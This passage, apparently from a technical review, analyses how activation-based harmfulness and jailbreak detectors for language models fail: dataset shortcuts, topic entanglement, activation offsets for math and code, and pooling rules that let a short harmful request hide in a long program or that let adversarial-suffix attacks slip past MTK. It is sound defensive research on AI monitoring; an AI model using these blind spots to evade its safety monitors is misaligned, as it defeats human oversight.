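Here e_w is the random vector for word w. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so if they also have about the same length, a new prompt in which word w has share f_w scores roughly in proportion to:

Σ_w f_w (p_w − q_w)

This is a word-frequency score, much like that of a naive Bayes classifier. It is high when a prompt uses words that are more common in the harmful dataset, whatever those words mean.

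Two further tests support this account. Early AUROC fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. AUROC near initialization was close to chance when Maruyama and Pace compared harmful prompts with the cleaned versions from *False Sense of Security*. But early AUROC rose again with the paraphrased versions, which suggests that the paraphrases have their own style. Some of the recovery in the table above may come from that style.

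By the end of training, AUROC on the reworded prompts was high again, unlike in the early snapshots, so the later directions didn't depend only on matching vocabulary. Still, an AUROC of 0.9 against Alpaca is no evidence that a detector measures harm, because a detector can reach that score on a model that has learned almost nothing.

This is also the least settled of the studies here. Maruyama and Pace call it exploratory, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected their post under its policy on AI-written text. They released their code, so others can check the result.

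### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers usually estimate a probe's accuracy by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat for each part. If every part contains prompts from every dataset, the probe is tested only on datasets it was also trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this method with leaving out one entire dataset at a time.

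The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, document or tool output. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training. Across four models, the gap between the two scores was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

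Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognised one of these datasets could label its prompts correctly. A classifier identified the source dataset of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy, against 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features out of a large set (here about 47 out of 131,072). With the unprocessed activations, accuracy was still 89.1%.

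Fomin then looked for features that helped the probe only because a certain dataset was in the training data. For feature j, let w_j be its weight in a probe trained on everything and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. Its retention is:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.1 without one dataset, retention is 0.05 and the feature is probably a shortcut. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5, the cut-off for a shortcut. A cut-off of 0.3 would give half as many, and 0.7 would give twice as many.

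Some shortcuts only identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin's examples are email formatting and the code patterns in certain injection datasets. The code patterns are the study's most direct link between shortcuts and source code, but Fomin does not report how often harmless code sets off a false alarm.

Removing all 14 features changed the average AUROC on datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, which is evidence against blaming the gap on them. Other features apparently carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for reducing a probe's dependence on particular datasets changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, possibly because the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that indicate harm.

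The removal test doesn't rule out shortcuts as a cause of the gap either, because it covered only 14 of the 131,072 features and used the sparse-feature probe instead of the one that produced the 0.996 and 0.912 figures. A held-out dataset may also contain a new type of attack that is harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that cross-validation overstates how well these probes perform on new data.

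### Risky topics in harmless requests

A probe may also respond to a request's topic. Security researchers, moderators and incident responders discuss malware and fraud for legitimate reasons. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell requests from these professionals apart from harmful ones. The main test set contains 70 pairs of requests on the same topic with similar phrasing. In each pair, one request asks for help causing harm and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program during an authorized investigation.

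The probes used the difference between the average activations on 100 AdvBench requests and on 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a second batch of AdvBench requests, then left it unchanged. "Broad AUROC" in the table measures how well the probes separate other AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts.

| Model | Broad AUROC | AUROC on pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
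|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

The probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. They scored the harmful request in a pair higher than its partner 83% to 93% of the time, so they retained some information about harm. But harmless requests on one topic often scored higher than harmful requests on another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the two error rates on the remaining pairs averaged 23% to 33%.

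Three other kinds of classifier trained on the same activations made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 21% of the harmless ones. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences also did well on the broad test but fell almost to chance on the pairs. The problem therefore comes at least partly from training on AdvBench and Alpaca, and isn't limited to activation-based classifiers.

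The XSTest results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged 40% to 80% of the benchmark's safe prompts, while the probes here blocked at most 1.2%. The type of classifier probably doesn't explain the difference, since the three alternatives blocked none. The studies also differed in the layer, the tokens and how they set the threshold, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Evidently, not all probes are sensitive to alarming words. XSTest includes questions about killing a Python process, which isn't a dangerous topic, whereas the paired requests do concern dangerous material.

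The activations contain the information needed to do better. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Word-based classifiers trained the same way also reached about 0.95, so the pairs must contain some telltale wording. The pairs are synthetic, and an automated judge judged the phrasing to match in only 72% of them across his four test sets.

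A prompt's topic can't explain why a detector would flag a question about loaves of bread. It better explains false alarms on harmless security code, such as a virus scanner or a test for a known software flaw, because that code shares its subject with real attacks.

### Do attacks in code teach a detector to distrust code?

Some jailbreaks present a harmful request as code, a cipher or LaTeX. If a harmful training set includes many of these and the harmless set is all plain prose, the format correlates with the harmful label. A probe could then learn to treat the format itself as a sign of harm and flag ordinary programs or equations.

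No known study measures whether such attacks raise a harmfulness detector's false-positive rate on harmless code, ciphers or LaTeX. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement, for a probe trained to recognise covert encoding in a model's output rather than harmfulness. The probe flagged 0% of harmless encoding tasks on Qwen 7B, 18.8% on Mistral 7B and 100% on Phi-3.5.

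Common training data could teach a detector to associate code and structured text with attacks. BIPIA, a dataset in the benchmark that Fomin used, has 15,000 prompts built around emails, code and tables, and 95.3% of them contain attacks. When Fomin broke down the probe's score for one jailbreak, a feature associated with non-English or encoded text made the third-largest contribution, and one for garbled characters also raised the score. The jailbreak was in ordinary English, however, so the labels on these features are only approximate.

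A similar problem occurs with harmless emails in the same benchmark. With emails from the Enron corpus in the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. With the whole corpus held out, it flagged 17.4%. When each of the other four harmless datasets was held out in turn, the probe flagged between 0.4% and 7.6%. With Enron held out, most of the emails left in the training data came from two injection datasets in which nearly every prompt is an attack.

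This is what the hypothesis would predict for email, but unfamiliarity could have the same effect. The type of score also matters, since a Mahalanobis-distance classifier on the same activations flagged 7.3% of the held-out emails. To separate the hypothesis from unfamiliarity, a researcher could leave the email attacks out of training along with the Enron emails. If false alarms fell, the attacks would be the likely cause. Code could be tested the same way, by training two probes that differ only in whether their harmful examples include attacks written as code, then comparing them on the same harmless programs.

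The hypothesis does not explain CAST's failure on math well. Lee and colleagues used harmful requests sorted by topic and describe no attacks disguised as equations. GSM8K's word problems also contain little mathematical notation.

### Asking the model to classify first

Another approach changes the text that the probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. The probe reads the activation at the end of this suffix, and the system then discards the suffix so that it doesn't affect the real reply. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues similarly appended a question about biological information.

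David and Fomin tested probes on three models, using only datasets that were not in the probe's training data. The suffix improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest average gain for any one model was about 4 points. They also tried a suffix with the meaningless labels "A" and "B", and one that only told the model to read carefully. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the change in AUROC, in points, and the change in the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

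| Suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

The meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones, so most of that gain seems to come from asking for a classification at all. Naming the real classes helped more at the strict threshold, at least on Llama and Gemma. Qwen's probe was already accurate, so it had little room to improve.

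The A/B suffix partly addresses the problem of surface features. It contains no attack vocabulary, so its gain can't come from adding trigger words. But the training datasets still differ in style, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now measures harm itself. The suffix improves ranking but not the choice of threshold, so a badly placed threshold would still cause false alarms.

The paper tested only chat-style prompts, with no tables or code, and calls any extension to such inputs "a conjecture, not a result". The suffix might help on these inputs, since a model asked to classify a sorting function may represent it as an ordinary programming task. But it might do nothing for code that is far from every training prompt.

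## Where math and code fall in activation space

A detector can misfire on a whole genre even if nothing in its training prompts linked that genre to harm. This occurs when the model's activations for the genre are shifted from those for ordinary chat in a direction that happens to raise the detector's score.

### How an offset moves the score

Suppose that the activation of a Python exercise equals the activation of a comparable chat request plus a fixed vector m, the same for every Python exercise. This vector is the genre's offset. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid is s(h) = w·h + b, so the offset changes it as follows:

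s(h + m) = w·(h + m) + b = s(h) + w·m

Every Python exercise's score shifts by the same amount, w·m, so harmful and harmless scripts keep their order and the AUROC within the genre doesn't change. But the threshold stays fixed, so the shift changes the false-positive rate.

To put numbers on this, suppose the scores of harmless chat prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful chat prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of harmless chat. If a genre's offset raises scores by δ standard deviations, the false-positive rate on that genre is:

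FPR = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Shift δ | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC within the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 5% | 91% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 26% | 99% | 0.983 |
| +2 | 64% | nearly 100% | 0.983 |

A shift of two standard deviations makes the detector useless on Python, even though the detector still ranks Python prompts as well as chat prompts. A downward shift reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more than a third of harmful requests. In a test comparing harmful chat with harmless Python, the problem would look like poor ranking, because a shift of two standard deviations lowers the AUROC for that comparison to 0.76.

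Real genres won't all follow this model. For example, their scores may also spread out more. If the standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the same threshold would flag about 14% of harmless prompts, even with no shift.

A developer can estimate m by subtracting the average activation on Alpaca from the average on GSM8K, then compute w·m and compare it with the spread of the scores. Sheng and colleagues' plot of CAST's scores on math is close to this measurement, but it covers only one detector on one model.

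### Why a probe would have any weight along the offset

A probe fitted as a difference of means, or by logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, is a weighted sum of its training activations. It therefore has no component in any direction orthogonal to all of them. An offset, however large, can change the probe's score only if part of it lies in the span of those activations.

Some of the probe's weight in the shared directions may be sampling error. Suppose activations vary independently in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a developer subtracts the average of 128 harmless prompts from the average of 128 harmful ones. The error in each dimension is about √(2/128), or 0.125, and over all 4,096 dimensions the errors form a vector of length about 8. If the true difference between the groups had length 6, the measured difference would have a length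 of about 10, and more of it would be error than signal. A genre whose offset lined up with the error would score too high or too low, even though the training prompts contained no information about that genre.

With 35,000 prompts on each side, the length of the error would shrink to about 0.5. Sampling error therefore better explains misfires in directions computed from a few hundred prompts than in probes trained on large collections. Its sign is also random, so two detectors built from different samples could make opposite errors on the same genre.

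### Measured overlap between datasets and safety

Fomin measured how much a real probe's weights overlap with directions that distinguish datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, activations from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.751, compared with 0.662 for activations from different datasets. The datasets are therefore somewhat separated in activation space.

Fomin then extracted the 16 directions that mattered most from a dataset classifier like the one described earlier. These directions contained 9.2% of the weight norm of the probe that detects malicious prompts. Random sets of 16 directions contained 0.4%, which matches the expected share of 16/4,096.

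That expected share applies to squared length, so the part of the weight vector within the dataset directions has about √0.092, or 0.30, of the vector's full length. For 16 random directions, the figure is about 0.06. The largest score change that an offset of a given length can cause is therefore about five times as large within the dataset directions as within the random ones.

When Fomin removed the 16 dataset directions from the activations, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of emails with planted instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks are hidden in the output of software tools.

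Fomin describes these results as consistent with partial overlap but does not claim they prove causal entanglement. Some overlap was likely from the start, because 11 of the 17 datasets used in the held-out tests have only one label, and a direction that identifies one of those datasets may reflect real harm. The benchmark also has no dedicated math set, so these measurements don't show where GSM8K falls relative to the probe.

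### When any offset looks suspicious

An offset can raise or lower a linear probe's score. A novelty detector, which scores an input by its distance from known harmless examples, behaves differently. If the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless centre μ, an offset changes it as follows:

d²(h + m) = d²(h) + 2(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹m + mᵀΣ⁻¹m

The middle term averages to zero over harmless inputs. The last term is positive for an offset in any direction, so every offset raises the average score.

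The two kinds of score are also sensitive to different offsets. In this hypothetical comparison, harmless activations again vary independently in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and both detectors' thresholds flag 5% of harmless chat.

| Offset of the genre | Flagged by the linear probe | Flagged by the novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations along the probe's weights | 64% | about 5% |
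| 0.2 standard deviations in every dimension, at right angles to the probe's weights | 5% | about 56% |

The squared distance of harmless chat prompts averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An offset of 2 in one direction adds only 4 to that average, whereas an offset of 0.2 in every dimension adds about 164. A genre that differs slightly from chat in many dimensions could therefore set off a novelty detector without affecting a probe.

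### What MTK treats as unusual

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a novelty detector designed to catch jailbreaks without being trained on any. MTK uses the order of its reference prompts instead of their distances.

MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 references from nearest to farthest from the new prompt's last-token activation, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and rises to 8.5 if three malicious references are closer than all ten.

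The averages from all the layers form the prompt's trajectory. MTK then applies an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Zhang and colleagues fitted the forest only to the trajectories of harmless prompts, so MTK flags prompts whose trajectories differ from those.

Tehabsim and colleagues expected harmless prompts to have low ranks throughout and jailbreaks to have higher ranks at some layers. They found the reverse for SAA, an attack that adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On three of the four models they tested, SAA prompts had lower ranks than harmless prompts, meaning that fewer malicious references came ahead of their harmless neighbours. An isolation forest can still flag such a prompt, because a trajectory can be unusually low as well as unusually high. From this, they conclude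 that MTK detects departures from harmless patterns rather than a growing degree of malice.

The reference bank determines what counts as a departure. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, then refitted the forest and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%. On Mistral, the SAA-like references reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

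On Llama-2, the three badly formatted references described earlier often ranked close to SAA prompts, and swapping them for ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC on SAA. Swapping out ordinary references had a much smaller effect, so the drop seems to come from removing the badly formatted ones in particular. Those references do little to explain why MTK missed most SAA attacks at the 5% threshold.

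These experiments don't show how MTK would treat math, because the harmless prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used for testing were general instructions, real users' chats and alarming-sounding questions, with no separate set for math or code. Ranks discard absolute distance, so a math problem far from all 1,600 references would still get the minimum average of 5.5 if its ten nearest references were harmless. MTK would probably flag it only if the offset also changed the usual order, for example by bringing several malicious references closer than the harmless ones.

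### Distances from two centres

Detectors with two centres, such as TrajGuard, use Mahalanobis distance but are not novelty detectors. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes another, called MLPM. At each layer, MLPM computes the distance from a prompt's last-token activation to the average for safe prompts and to the average for unsafe prompts, then converts the two distances into a probability of harm. A weighted combination of the layers gives the final score.

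Both distances use the same covariance matrix Σ, and this matters for unfamiliar input. With squared distances, the part that depends only on how unusual the input is cancels:

d²(h, μ_safe) − d²(h, μ_unsafe) = 2(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The resulting score is linear, with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe). As with any probe, an offset can raise or lower the score, but the weights are smaller in directions where the training prompts vary widely. If those prompts vary in style, an offset mostly along the stylistic directions should therefore change the score little.

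MLPM uses unsquared distances, so the cancellation isn't exact. Suppose an input is at distance 5 from the safe centre and 4 from the unsafe one, which makes the squared distances 25 and 16. If an offset adds 10,000 to both squared distances, the distances become about 100.12 and 100.08, and the difference between them shrinks from 1 to less than 0.05. Such a large offset moves the layer's probability towards one half, whereas it would make a novelty detector more likely to raise an alarm.

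Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted MLPM to WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and jailbreak-like forms, and tested it on 1,319 GSM8K math problems and 164 coding prompts. It flagged none of them on any instruction-tuned model, including versions of Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen. With Llama 8B Instruct, it also flagged no MMLU questions, but it flagged about 4% of Alpaca instructions, which are ordinary requests. It did slightly worse on code with base models, which have had no instruction tuning, flagging at most 7 of the 164 prompts (4.3%, on OLMo2 7B).

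MLPM also failed badly on one other combination of model and dataset. With DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, it flagged 51% of 2,744 MMLU questions but none of the GSM8K or coding prompts. The base version of Llama 8B fell in between, with 9.4% of MMLU questions flagged. An offset shared by multiple-choice questions could produce this pattern if its effect on the score depended on the model's training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not measure the offset, so this is only a possible explanation. The detector's average F1 on harmful-prompt benchmarks was 85% for the distilled model, so the problem was not apparent from that score.

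The choice of detector affects how much math gets flagged, too. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested simpler detectors that read a single layer and were trained on the same data. On OLMo2 7B, one of these flagged 15.7% of GSM8K and another flagged none of it. Because the model and training prompts were the same, this difference is hard to explain by the position of math in activation space alone.

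Fomin's comparison of a two-centre Mahalanobis classifier with logistic regression gives similar evidence, though none of its five harmless sets contained only math or code. The Mahalanobis classifier had a lower false-positive rate on all five, including the Enron emails discussed earlier. For example, its rate was 4.5% on a set of varied user prompts, compared with 7.6% for logistic regression, and 0.5% compared with 2.0% on general instructions from OpenOrca. However, the Mahalanobis classifier also caught far fewer of the attacks hidden in emails, detecting 34% on LLMail compared with 71% for logistic regression. Part of its advantage on harmless text may come from flagging less overall.

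### How AlphaSteer leaves harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer, the steering method that Sheng and colleagues compared with CAST, gives indirect evidence about where math lies. It has no threshold. It multiplies each activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result, scaled by a strength λ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues wanted Δh to be nearly zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones. To meet the first condition, they collected harmless activations as the columns of a matrix H_b and looked for its null space, the directions at right angles to every column. A matrix that responds only to those directions maps each collected activation to exactly zero.

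Few if any directions are exactly at right angles to all the activations from thousands of varied prompts. Sheng and colleagues therefore computed the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how large the harmless activations are along each direction, and treated the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this leaves about 2,460 directions for steering and protects the other 1,640 or so, where harmless activations are largest.

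If the columns of Û are the directions available for steering, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything else from an activation. Sheng and colleagues set Δ = Δ̃P and chose Δ̃ to minimise:

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

Here H_m contains the activations of malicious prompts and every column of R is the refusal vector r. The first term makes the output for malicious prompts resemble r, and the second discourages large weights.

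Because all the columns of R are the same, the solution has a simple form. The matrix Δ can only ever produce multiples of r, so for some vector v:

Δh = (v·h) r

AlphaSteer is therefore equivalent to a linear score, v·h, that sets how much of the refusal vector to add. It differs from an ordinary probe because v has no component in the protected directions. A genre's offset m changes the amount of steering by v·m, which is zero for an offset of any size that lies entirely within those directions.

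In an invented three-dimensional example, harmless chat uses only the first two dimensions, so AlphaSteer protects them and has v = (0, 0, 0.1). An ordinary probe has some leftover weight on the first dimension, with w = (0.1, 0, 0.2) and a threshold of 1.

| Prompt | Activation | Probe's score | Share of refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat | (3, 2, 0) | 0.3 | 0% |
| Harmful chat | (3, 2, 10) | 2.3 | 100% |
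| Math problem | (40, −5, 0.5) | 4.1 | 5% |

The probe gives the math problem the highest score of the three, while AlphaSteer hardly changes the problem's activations. These activations are far from those of the chat prompts, but the difference lies almost entirely in directions that chat activations also span.

### Removing math from the fitting data

AlphaSteer's harmless data consisted of 10,000 Alpaca prompts, 4,000 from CoCoNot (a dataset about when models should decline requests) and 900 from the MATH training set. The math data might explain why AlphaSteer kept the models' math ability when CAST did not. To check, Sheng and colleagues removed it and refitted the matrix.

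| Model | Test | Unmodified model | AlphaSteer | AlphaSteer fitted without math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 45% | 46% | 48% |
| | GSM8K | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| | GSM8K | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH-500 | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| | GSM8K | 79% | 79% | 78% |

The largest drop, for Qwen on GSM8K, was four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. The results for Qwen and Gemma are the most informative because adding the refusal vector to every prompt left both models with almost no math ability. They could hardly have kept their accuracy if AlphaSteer had added much of that vector to math problems.

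Sheng and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of an activation's energy (its squared length) that falls within the space harmless prompts occupy. For math prompts, average coverage fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 when they removed the math data. Most of the energy in math activations therefore lies in directions shared with other harmless prompts.

The coverage figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The uncovered share more than doubled, from 3% to 8%. Sheng and colleagues also didn't subtract the average activation before finding the protected directions, so a large component common to all prompts would raise coverage for any text. Without a coverage figure for harmful prompts, it's hard to judge how high 0.92 is. Alpaca may also contain some arithmetic, and Sheng and colleagues don't explain how they identified the math data they removed. The accuracy results are stronger evidence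 because they reflect the size of the steering.

Together, these findings are evidence against the idea that math activations point in directions that ordinary prompts never use. Math could still lie far from ordinary prompts, because two activations can share the same directions and be far apart, as in the invented example. An ordinary probe could also still misfire on math, because an offset in familiar directions can change its score, whereas an offset in entirely new directions would have no effect.

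CAST's failure on the same benchmarks and models is consistent with these findings, because an activation can be nearly orthogonal to the condition vector while most of its energy lies in directions where activations from harmless prompts are also large.

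## Combining token scores in long programs and documents

Code, logs and tables often run to thousands of tokens. A detector that scores every token has to reduce the scores to one number before applying a threshold, a step that researchers call pooling. A pooling rule that works on a 25-token word problem can flag or miss almost everything in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

### From many scores to one

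Let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be a linear probe's score for token t in a prompt of T tokens. These are common ways to compute the prompt's score, S:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Last token | S = s_T |
| Mean | S = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ |
| Maximum | S = maxₜ sₜ |
| Moving average | eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁, then S = maxₜ eₜ |
| Attention-weighted | S = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) |
| Rolling mean | S = the highest mean of any M neighbouring scores |

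In the moving average, α is the weight of the newest token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used α = 0.5, so a token's influence halves with every token that follows. In attention-weighted pooling, training sets both q, which determines each token's weight aₜ, and v, which determines its score. The weights add up to 1.

In this invented example, two programs are each 10,000 tokens long, ordinary tokens score −2 and the threshold is 0. The first program is harmless but has one token that scores 8, perhaps an alarming variable name. The second contains a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 4. For attention-weighted pooling, assume that the token scoring 8 and each harmful token get 150 times the weight of an ordinary token.

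| Rule | Harmless program | Program with harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8.0, flags it wrongly | 4.0, flags it correctly |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 3.0, flags it wrongly | 4.0, flags it correctly |
| Rolling mean, M = 16 | −1.4, passes it correctly | 4.0, flags it correctly |
| Attention-weighted | −1.9, passes it correctly | 0.6, flags it correctly |
| Mean | −2.0, passes it correctly | −2.0, passes it wrongly |

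Attention-weighted pooling classifies both programs correctly at this length, but if the second program grows to 100,000 tokens, its score falls to −1.6 and the detector misses the request. The table omits last-token reading because its result depends on how much information the model carries forward to the final position.

### How false alarms accumulate

Under a maximum rule, one bad token is enough to flag a prompt. If each harmless token has a probability p of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the false-positive rate is:

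FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p at one in 100,000, the rate grows as follows:

| Tokens in the prompt | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 900,000 | 99.99% |

Keeping the rate at 1% for prompts of 900,000 tokens would require a per-token error rate of about one in 90 million.

Token errors are correlated in practice. Each activation depends on earlier tokens, so neighbouring tokens share whatever context caused the probe's error, and a program repeats the same names throughout. Errors therefore tend to cluster, so more prompts have none. If the errors above came in runs of 50, only about 2% of prompts with 100,000 tokens would contain an error, instead of 63%.

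Figures from Alfano and colleagues suggest that false positives cluster somewhat within conversations. They divided conversations with AI agents into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. Their probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless conversations, and their other figures imply that these conversations averaged about 13 chunks. If errors were independent, the probe would have flagged about 10% of harmless conversations, but it flagged 5.4%. Uneven lengths may explain part of the difference, because a few long conversations could contain many of the flagged chunks.

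A maximum rule can fail on short prompts too. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes trained only on the last token of each prompt. The probes flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's safe prompts on three models when read at the last token, but flagged every safe prompt when their maximum score over all tokens was used. Most XSTest prompts are a single short question, so length can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the probes weren't trained on earlier positions, so their scores there mean little. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly reports that, for directions fitted at the last token, taking the maximum gave a lower AUROC than reading the last token in every comparison.

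### How a mean hides a short passage

A mean can instead miss a short harmful request in a long program. If k harmful tokens each score g points above the rest, they raise the mean of a T-token program by gk/T. In the example above, g is 6 and k is 50, so the harmful request adds 0.03 to the score of a 10,000-token program and 0.0003 to that of a 900,000-token one. The request would have to fill a third of the program to reach the threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced their moving average for this reason, and their mean probe did worse than even the smallest separate classifier they tested.

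Averaging token scores helps keep isolated errors from flagging harmless text, but it doesn't remove an offset that affects every token. If a table's format raises each token's score by 2.5, the mean, maximum, moving average and rolling mean all rise by 2.5. In the example, this increase would be enough to flag a table with no unusual tokens. Random token errors largely cancel in a long average, but the offset remains, so a mean probe would flag nearly every long table of this kind.

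Averaging can also make a score depend directly on length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined probes that classify claims as true or false by comparing the activations of two versions of a text. The activations differed only at the last token, so averaging divided the difference by the text's length. On one dataset, removing this effect lowered the share of claims that a probe classified as true from 66% to 55%. These probes didn't measure harmfulness, but a score that shrinks as text gets longer would be a problem for any detector with a fixed threshold.

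### Gemini probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both faults. They trained all but one of their probes on about 3,200 short prompts, and set the thresholds on short prompts too. To make long test prompts, they combined requests with code from GitHub repositories. Some were harmless coding requests from real users, and others were requests for cyberattacks. The 812 harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

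Two new pooling rules are MultiMax and the rolling attention probe. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each head. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each 10-token window and takes the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, found another design.

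| Probe | Harmless short code flagged | Harmless long code flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

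The mean probe and the attention-weighted probe trained on short prompts rarely flag long code because they rarely flag any long prompt. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results it caused no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks. The likely cause is dilution, as in the invented example.

The moving average catches nearly all long attacks, but its false-positive rate is about 13 times as high on long code as on short code. If errors were independent, the increase would be much larger. Even if the short prompts were 10,000 tokens long, a 900,000-token prompt would give the probe 90 chances of a false positive, for a false-positive rate of about 60%. If the short prompts were shorter than that, the expected rate would be even higher.

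Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. It flagged 10 of 812 harmless long prompts. Training an attention-weighted probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They say their findings informed the probes Google deployed, but they don't specify which design Google uses.

These results also depended on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose it by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack. When they raised the weight to 50 times, the moving average's false-positive rate on long code fell from 13.6% to 4.2%. The rolling attention probe's rate fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, but the share of long attacks it missed rose from 3% to 10%.

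### Training probes to ignore isolated spikes

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed how the probe learns as well as how it pools. During training, they average the scores in each 16-token window and give the window this weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

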